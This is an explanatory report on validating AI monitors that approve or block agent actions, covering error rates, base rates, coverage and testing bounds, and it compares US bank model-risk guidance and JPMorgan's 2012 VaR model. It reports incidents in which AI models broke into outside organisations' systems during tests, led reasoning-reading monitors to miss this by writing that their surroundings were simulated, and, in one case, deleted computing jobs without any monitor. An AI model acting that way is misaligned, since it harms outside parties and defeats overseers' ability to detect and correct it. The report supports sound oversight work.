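# How to validate the AI monitors that decide what AI agents may do

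## What an AI monitor decides and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending data. At first people approved each risky step themselves, but now a second model often does. A monitor is a model that judges another AI system's actions, text or internal state. A gate is a monitor that decides, before an action runs, whether to allow it. Monitors err by letting harmful actions through or by stopping harmless ones. Validating a monitor means checking whether it does its intended job and finding where it does not. Banks have validated their own models under formal US guidance since 2011.

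*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of the monitor that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, gives a typical example. A user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, some on the user's own machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern to pick out the old ones and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic says the monitor should block the command, even though no attacker is involved and the user asked for branches to be deleted, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

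If the user had asked for the old branches on the server to be deleted, the same command would have been harmless. Whether an action counts as harmful therefore depends on what somebody authorised. Two careful people can label the same case differently, and every error rate for a monitor is calculated from labels like these.

### Kinds of monitor

The gate in Claude Code is a prompted language model, which means a general-purpose model that receives written instructions and a record of the agent's actions, and returns a verdict. Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor works the same way. It prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set.

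A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It can be very small. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, built one that uses only counts of the tools an agent called and ten other features, such as the length of the session. However, a classifier may learn the quirks of its examples. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent sessions ranked the sessions of a second collection better than chance, although one was nearly perfect when they trained it on sessions from the second collection. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did well on the second, though Meta had earlier tried out its prompt on that collection.

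A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its output. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a probe reuses computation the model already performs and can give a signal before a harmful action is complete.

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary behaviour looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no labelled attacks. But unusual behaviour is not the same as harmful behaviour. A programmer's agent routinely deletes branches, so an anomaly detector might not flag the command above.

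What a monitor reads matters as much as how it works. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It then ran newer monitors on the records. The monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

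### Before the action or afterwards

A monitor can also review records after the agent has finished. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of both arrangements. Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. After the incidents, it added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

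A gate has to answer within seconds, while the agent waits, and can use only what has happened so far. A reviewer can read the whole session and connect steps that looked harmless one at a time, but it can't prevent what has already happened. So when Abbasi and colleagues report the share of hijacked sessions that a detector catches, they mean sessions found later.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can be enough when people can undo the harm, such as a bad edit to a file with a saved history. It is of little use against a leaked password or a deletion without a backup. Anthropic made a similar distinction in April 2026, when it called its after-the-fact monitoring a significant defence against threats that it could recover from.

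### Two error rates and a threshold

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) equates misses with type II errors in statistical testing and false alarms with type I errors. The two rates have different denominators. A 20% miss rate is a share of the harmful actions, which may be only a handful, while a 0.5% false-alarm rate is a share of nearly everything the agent does.

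Most monitors produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the monitor blocks or raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss less but interrupt more. Reducing both rates at once requires a better monitor. A threshold set to achieve a particular catch rate can also fall short of it on new data. Abbasi and colleagues set their thresholds so that each detector would catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, but on new sessions from the same collection, one detector caught 77% and another 68%.

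### The base rate

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful, regardless of the monitor used.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and a gate has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The gate catches 40 of the harmful actions and misses 10. It also blocks about 50 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so 40 of its roughly 90 blocks are correct. If the agent improves and only 5 of its 10,000 actions are harmful, the same gate catches 4 of them and still blocks about 50 harmless ones, so only 4 of its roughly 54 blocks are correct.

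| | 50 harmful actions | 5 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 40 | 4 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 45% | 7% |

In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of blocks that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

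*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harm, reports precision at a stated base rate with this formula.

Accuracy is misleading here. When 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the gate decides 9,940 cases correctly, or 99.4%, but a gate that allowed everything would score 99.5%.

Published tests mostly hide how far a monitor's precision falls when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures and the detector's precision was near 97%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

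The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 12% if the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 4% if they all resembled attacks. Anyone who reports a false-alarm rate should describe the harmless cases in the test.

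Real base rates are hard to find. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Milder harm, like a wrongly deleted branch, must be far more common, but its rate is still far below the 50% attack rate of a balanced test set.

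A gate with a precision of 7% is not necessarily bad. If a needless block only makes the agent retry once, 50 of them in 10,000 actions are acceptable for catching four harmful ones. In a queue for human reviewers, the same precision means that about thirteen in fourteen cases are harmless, and reviewers stop expecting to find anything. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors fell on safe runs, and warns that repeated false warnings make users less willing to respond to the next one. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training environments and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Dismissing a correct alarm also corrupts the statistics, because the alarm then counts as a false one.

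### Coverage and calibration

A monitor's miss rate covers only the actions it checks, and its coverage is the share of an agent's actions that it checks. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative count for the gate in OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 run inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely, and 720 reach the gate. This design is sensible because the sandbox limits the damage, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do something harmful inside the sandbox that the gate never checks.

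Later review can cover a much smaller share of actions. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's offline monitors read 25% of the consequential internal actions by common coding agents, for instance, and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If harmful actions are spread evenly, a monitor that misses 20% of the harmful actions it reads would catch one in five of all harmful actions at 25% coverage, and one in 625 at 0.2% coverage. The blogger reports that the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating all occurred in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

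A monitor that outputs a probability of harm is calibrated if that probability matches how often harm occurs. For example, about 30% of the actions it gives a 30% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. Calibration lets an operator set the blocking threshold according to how much damage each kind of error does. If a miss does a hundred times the damage of a false alarm, the operator should block any action whose probability of harm exceeds about 1%.

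A monitor calibrated at one base rate will be miscalibrated at another. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test set where half the cases are attacks, and it gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful. That score means the evidence is nine times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. In a deployment where one action in 200 is harmful, the same evidence implies only about a 4% chance of harm. The monitor still ranks actions in the same order, so a test of ranking would not detect the change. Calibration alone also doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that gave every action in the worked example a 0.5% chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

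### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a gate faces a set of harmful test actions and blocks all of them. How low must its miss rate be?

If the gate's true miss rate is p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When that probability is 5% or less, a clean run would be unlikely at a miss rate of p or higher, so a tester who sees one can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The smallest n that satisfies (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05 is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

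| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure does not ruin the exercise, but it raises the number of tests needed to rule out a 5% failure rate to 93. If the developers repair the monitor after a failure and run the same cases again, a clean result no longer counts, because those cases have shaped the monitor. The repaired version needs a held-out set, meaning test cases that its developers have never seen.

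Doctors know a shortcut for this bound as the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the statistician Hanley explained the rule in a 1983 paper on whether people such as surgeons can take a short run of successes to mean that everything is all right. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for such effects, which applies directly to monitors too.

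The hard part of testing a monitor is finding harmful actions. At a base rate of 0.5%, collecting 59 real ones means correctly labelling about 11,800 actions. Anthropic had only 52 real cases for its test of Claude Code's gate, because each one required the agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. Even if the gate had caught all 52, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.6%. Companies therefore invent test cases, and Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's normal internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

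The derivation multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is right only if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no hint about the next. Invented cases may not meet this condition. Suppose a tester writes six scenarios and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the gate always treats the ten wordings of a scenario alike, the 60 tests give only as much information as six. Six clean tests rule out only miss rates above 39%, while 60 clean, independent tests would rule out those above 5%. The tests also have to resemble the cases the gate will meet. An attacker looking for a weak spot does not pick cases at random, so the bound does not cover such attacks.

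Dependence also matters for false alarms when an operator uses the rate for single actions to estimate the rate for whole tasks. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% over a ten-step task if the steps are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the rate for the task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect agents leaking information. With a 5% rate per call, the probe would have flagged about 69% of episodes if the calls were independent, but it flagged 59% because flags clustered in the same episodes.

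### Which errors come to light

In the worked example, each of the 50 false alarms stops an action that somebody wanted. The 10 misses are among the 9,910 actions that the gate allowed, or one in every 991, and they look like the others at the time.

People react quickly to interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who tired of approving actions by hand switched to a mode without restrictions or wrote standing exceptions; a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that quietly downgraded certain requests on national-security grounds. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that criticism made the company change course within two days. The secrecy annoyed people, perhaps more than the restriction did.

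A monitor's misses can take months to surface, if they surface at all. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) noted that one of the company's four incidents, from April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of relevant ones, so the company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It has since tested its new live blocking monitors on these behaviours and reports that they catch them reliably, but it could run those tests only after the incidents had been found.

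Sometimes damage is the only sign of a gap in monitoring. According to the blogger's summary of the August risk report, an agent running outside any monitoring at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of the agent from the missing jobs. A failure that causes no visible damage can last much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for the company's outside contractors, about 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flags, so the record was empty for those eleven months, just as it would have been if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. A later search of the stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

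## The bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to its replacement in 2026

On 4 April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance covers only some of the AI monitors a bank might use.

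### Why supervisors issued SR 11-7

By 2011 banks were applying models to more complicated products and to larger questions, such as how much risk a whole bank was carrying. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says a model can do damage because it is wrong, or because people use a sound model for a purpose or in conditions it wasn't built for. When the OCC (2011) announced the guidance, its senior deputy comptroller for economics, Mark Levonian, put more weight on misuse. He said that many of the model problems of recent years came from improper use or weak internal governance, just as most car accidents are the driver's fault.

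The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, which means criticism of a model by informed people who can get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that this takes incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a product launch lacks the incentive to criticize the model, and a validator has no influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The agencies suggested judging influence by whether the bank had ever changed a model, or the way it used one, because of a validation.

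The supervisors told banks to validate each model before first use, review it at least once a year, and validate it again after any material change. If a validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. When users overrode a model, the bank was to record the reasons and track the results. A high rate of overrides often means a model needs revision.

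The supervisors also warned banks not to rely on complaints from a model's users. Users object when a model works against them, but seldom when its errors favour them, and they may think a model is safe because the results look good. People who use AI agents likewise notice false alarms more than misses, so developers who tune a gate in response to complaints will tend to make it miss more.

A more cautious model isn't always safer. The supervisors wanted banks that called a model conservative to define and measure that conservatism, and noted that users begin to discount a model that is too conservative. Similarly, constant approval requests led some users of OpenAI's coding agent to switch to its unrestricted mode.

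### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The complexity requirement is new. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without using such theory. A gate that blocked every command containing the word "delete" would not be a model, even if much depended on it.

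The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 guidance defined it as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 guidance limits it to adverse financial consequences. If an agent leaks customers' records, the new definition covers the leak only to the extent that it costs somebody money. The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a notice it added to its 2011 letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

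How much scrutiny a model deserves depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions rest on the model's output. A bank can measure exposure, for instance by the size of a loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks as riskier than one that doesn't. The overall model risk reflects both inherent risk and materiality, but the agencies give no formula for combining them.

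A bank might measure a gate's exposure by the number and size of the payments, deletions and data transfers that the gate decides. If the bank classes the gate as immaterial, it may do no more than list the gate, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Those conditions can arise without any change to the gate. For example, if the bank lets an agent that drafts letters also send them, the gate's mistakes start to reach customers.

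Banks should also assess risk across all their models, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. If two gates each miss 20% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 4% of harmful actions get past both. If the gates run on the same language model and miss exactly the same actions, 20% get past both.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, extends this reasoning to populations of agents. They model many agents that share one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other systems run. The average loss in the worst cases then has a floor that adding more agents doesn't lower. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this floor and that only limiting the agents' dependence on the shared model can. However, their parameters are illustrative,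 and part of the argument assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. A gate is meant to stop such actions in time, so the result applies more clearly to monitors that review records afterwards.

### Who may do the validating

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge. The people who provide it need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. SR 26-2 differs more from the 2011 guidance in what it requires of validation.

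In 2011 the supervisors wrote that validation generally "should be done by people who are not responsible for development or use" of the model and who have no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the work, but it was essential that an independent party review that work critically and do further checks. The supervisors also wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations. The 2026 text includes none of this, and the agencies now write that the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

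Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes this as a de-emphasis of independence. That is fair, although the texts differ less than the two quotations suggest. Supervisors had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. The 2026 guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them.

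Under the 2011 wording, a team that built a gate and also tested it needed somebody independent to check the test. The team could argue under the 2026 wording that its test was rigorous enough without that check, though the bank would still have to show where independent challenge came from. Developers can believe in good faith that a weak test is rigorous, for example when they rerun old cases on a repaired gate. An outsider is more likely to ask for new cases.

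### The three parts of validation

Both texts divide validation into an assessment of conceptual soundness, an analysis of outcomes and ongoing monitoring of the model. Applied to an AI monitor, they lead to these questions:

| Part of validation | Question for an AI monitor | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Does the monitor receive the information it needs, and is its design suited to the decision? | A validator can read a language model's instructions but can't see from them how the model will apply them |
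| Outcomes analysis | Were the allowed actions harmless and the blocked ones harmful? | Missed harm may stay hidden, and a blocked action has no outcome |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does the monitor still work, and does it still see the same actions? | Agents, tools and attackers change quickly, and a vendor may update the monitor |

**Conceptual soundness** covers a model's design, assumptions, judgements and choice of data. A validator can learn a lot about a simple classifier by listing its inputs. For example, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues built from counts of tool calls doesn't take the user's request as an input, so it can't directly distinguish an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. With a language model, the validator has to rely more on experiments. The Federal Reserve accepts that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical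 than a review of theory.

The 2011 guidance described sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and checks whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. To test a gate this way, the validator could reword a command without altering its effect. If the verdict changes, the gate is responding to the wording. Comparing two monitors is also useful, but the supervisors warned in 2011 that close agreement between a model and its benchmark can give false comfort. This is especially likely when both monitors run on the same language model.

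**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what then happened. A bank can automatically check a model's forecasts of daily trading losses every trading day, about 250 times a year. Credit models take longer to check, but a bank notices when a borrower stops paying. A gate's decisions are seldom so easy to check, because its misses tend to stay hidden and nobody can observe what a blocked action would have done. Lenders have the second problem too, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. To validate a gate, people therefore have to investigate and label samples of both allowed and blocked actions.

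In 2011 the supervisors distinguished between testing a model on data held back during development and back-testing it, which means comparing its forecasts with actual results from a period not used in development. They called the first important but no substitute for the second. By that standard, a gate's score on a held-out set of invented attacks is evidence from development, and its back-test begins when it starts to judge real actions. The supervisors also wrote that validation is an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. A validator can learn little about a gate's miss rate from a month in which the agent attempted almost nothing harmful.

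**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. For a gate, the most important change may be a new version of the agent it monitors. The 2011 guidance also recommended process verification, which included checking that every component worked as designed, that only approved people could change the code, and that the bank logged every change. A routine check that Anthropic's biology filters were running could have revealed that they were off for its outside contractors, whereas an accuracy test would not have.

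If a model's performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank generally considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. In 2011 the supervisors added a safeguard called parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the original and adjusted versions against the same actual results. If the adjusted version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. This method suits gates because a new version can judge live actions while only the old version's verdicts take effect.

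### Early use, inventories and vendors

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, for example for an urgent business need. In such cases, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The exception in the 2011 text covered cases where validation was not feasible, for example because data were scarce. The 2011 text also told banks to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix, an instruction that SR 26-2 does not include.

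Companies that deploy AI monitors can often claim both grounds, because real attacks are scarce and the agent is already working. But putting a gate into service early may lead people to relax other controls. A bank could keep human approval for irreversible actions until it has enough evidence about the gate.

An inventory is a record of the models that a bank uses or is developing. SR 26-2 describes inventories as common practice and says that a good one contains enough information to understand the models' risks, individually and together. The 2011 guidance was more specific and said that an inventory should record each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions on use, and last update and validation dates, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation. For a gate, a new set of written instructions could be such a variation. An inventory of monitors won't reveal an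 agent that has no monitor, like the one that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic, so the bank also needs a list of its agents.

A bank that buys a coding agent will often get the vendor's gate with it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still considers it sound practice to understand the product's design and performance and to check that it remains reliable. In 2011 the supervisors also told banks to obtain test results and known limitations from vendors, to monitor performance using their own outcomes, and to plan for the product's withdrawal. The bank's own outcomes are essential for a gate because a vendor's published error rates may not hold for the bank's agents. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained similarly failed on an unfamiliar collection of sessions.

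### What the agencies loosened

The Federal Reserve says examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The joint 2011 text has no asset threshold and lets smaller banks with simpler models do less, although Orrick gives $1 billion as the earlier threshold.

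The 2026 guidance drops the annual review and the detailed expectations for boards and internal auditors. According to Orrick, the agencies also removed discussions of process verification, override analysis, parallel outcomes analysis and specific benchmarking procedures. Banks may continue all of these practices. Several of them address problems that AI monitors have already had, so a company that borrows from bank practice would benefit from reading the withdrawn 2011 text too.

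According to Orrick, feedback from banks and comments from the OCC suggested that people were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at community banks, which helps explain the agencies' cuts. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that the guidance didn't require those banks to validate their models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its own bulletin on the new text, also withdraws a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Systems that raise alerts about suspicious payments are the closest thing in banking to an AI monitor. Only the general guidance now applies to them, and it may not apply to those that follow fixed rules.

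### What footnote 3 excludes

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. For anything it doesn't cover, a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the appropriate controls.

Suppose a bank needs a gate to decide whether an agent may send a file outside the bank. It could build the gate in several ways:

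- **A prompted language model** is generative AI, so footnote 3 excludes it. The agencies don't define generative AI, and a bank could argue that a model which answers only "allow" or "block" is classifying rather than generating. But the footnote refers to kinds of model, not kinds of output, so the exclusion probably applies.
- **A small trained classifier** that returns a probability of harm is statistical and non-generative. It stays in scope if it is complex enough to count as a model, and the agencies don't say how complex that is.
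- **A probe** is also a small statistical classifier, but it reads the activations of a generative model and can't work without it. A bank might treat the probe as part of the excluded system. The better reading seems to be that it is in scope, because it produces its own estimate and has its own threshold and error rates to validate.
- **A fixed rule**, such as a list of forbidden destinations, is out because it isn't a model at all.

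Suppose the bank replaces the classifier with a language model that catches more attacks. This change takes the gate out of the guidance, even though the gate's inherent risk has probably risen with its complexity. Its exposure and purpose are unchanged, because it still decides on the same actions.

SR 11-7 might not have covered every language-model gate either. Its definition of a model accepted qualitative inputs but required a quantitative output. A probability clearly meets that requirement, but a bare verdict may not. Shortly before the guidance was replaced, Sharma (2026), who leads model risk work at Citigroup, wrote in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the definition might be too narrow for systems that adapt and start actions by themselves.

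### Whether the exclusion makes sense

The main argument for excluding generative AI is that it changes too fast for any fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets the footnote this way, and not as a statement that banks need no governance for the technology. Sharma's account of the difficulties supports this argument. The older tools depend on a model staying the same between reviews, but an adaptive system can change its behaviour without formal redevelopment. Banks had also turned the flexible 2011 guidance into routine, so if the agencies had included generative AI now, banks might have settled into procedures that soon made no sense.

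On the other side, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies have left bankers to work out agentic AI on their own. Sharma had warned that abandoning SR 11-7 could create a regulatory vacuum just as banks were using opaque systems for important decisions, and wanted continuous monitoring added to the existing principles. SR 26-2 also seems flexible enough to have included agentic AI, since it lets the timing and method of validation vary with the model and how often it changes, and imposes no enforceable requirements.

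For gates, the case against the exclusion is stronger. A general-purpose agent may do thousands of different things, and its correct output is hard to define. A gate makes one narrow kind of decision, and people can label each decision right or wrong, though they may not always agree. Its operator can also keep a version fixed long enough to test it, if the vendor allows it. The speed argument applies more to the agent than to the gate, although a change in the agent is still a reason to retest the gate.

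Meanwhile, supervisors have begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The three agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described that request as still planned.

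The OCC went further on 4 November and issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. SR 26-2 probably covers neither, because the first follows fixed rules and the second is generative.

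According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some model risk principles instructive for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast a system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice and how much it depends on a vendor's updates. The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the framework doesn't fill the gap left by footnote 3, because it comes from only one of the three agencies and, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves.

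The UK and Canada set the scope of their guidance differently from the US. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. As published, its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it could cover a gate that returns only a verdict. Independent validation is one of its five principles. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Under the US and Canadian guidance, a bank that used the same language-model gate in New York and Toronto would have to manage it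 as a model only in Toronto.

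## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model: a limit loosened by changing the measurement

In January 2012, nine months after US supervisors issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the trading risk of its Chief Investment Office. The office was over its risk limit at the time. The new model cut its measured risk by nearly half, which brought the office back under the limit without reducing its positions. The office later lost more than $6 billion.

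The limit applied to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% VaR of $100 million, its owner expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses on those days will be.

Two investigations published their findings in early 2013. On 16 January, JPMorgan Chase announced the findings of its own management task force in a notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2013). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on 15 March, and the hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), includes the subcommittee's report and many of the bank's internal emails.

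### How the breach ended

The losses came from the office's synthetic credit portfolio, which traders in London ran. They dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. During 2011, the amount of debt that the portfolio's contracts covered grew from $4 billion to $51 billion.

The office also wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011 staff estimated that changes to models could provide about $7 billion of the reduction. So the office was already counting on new measurements before it had trouble with its VaR limit.

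In January the traders added positions, and the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Under JPMorgan's rules, a unit in breach had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit granted a one-off exception. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an exception.

Meanwhile, the office had a new VaR model awaiting approval. Staff calculated from figures for 18 January that it would lower the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. In separate emails, staff advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the bank's quantitative research group, and predicted final approval on the following Monday, after which "limit issues should therefore cease". When the bank applied the new model to its figures for 27 January, its total VaR fell by $53 million from the previous day, to $108 million,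 and was back under the limit.

By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion, three times its size in December. Ina Drew, the head of the office, then wanted no more trades until everyone had discussed a plan for reducing the portfolio. On 6 April the press reported that a JPMorgan trader, the "London Whale", was distorting the market. Later that month staff found that faulty market data had made the office's VaR about $10 million too low for five business days. In May the bank went back to the old model, and executives told the OCC that the losses stood at about $1.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the eventual total.

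### What the validators noticed and what they missed

JPMorgan validated the new model, and its reviewers noticed part of the problem. According to the draft review published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which made the process error-prone and hard to scale. In an exchange of emails, the reviewers asked the office to re-examine its data, look for other sources, and verify the data for days when outside dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's own investment bank. In the same exchange, the office was told to go ahead with the model, and it did so without completing the fixes.

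Approving a model with conditions can be reasonable if someone enforces the conditions. SR 11-7 required caution in using a deficient model, but JPMorgan's office ignored this, relying on the new figure to clear a breach and then tripling its portfolio.

The reviewers missed an arithmetic error. The model used relative changes in hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. According to Forensic Legibility's *case 088*, an online account of the affair, the task force found that a spreadsheet formula divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. If a hazard rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the difference is 0.2 and the average is 1.1, so the relative change is about 18%. Dividing by the sum, 2.2, gives 9%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change and made the market look half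 as volatile as it was.

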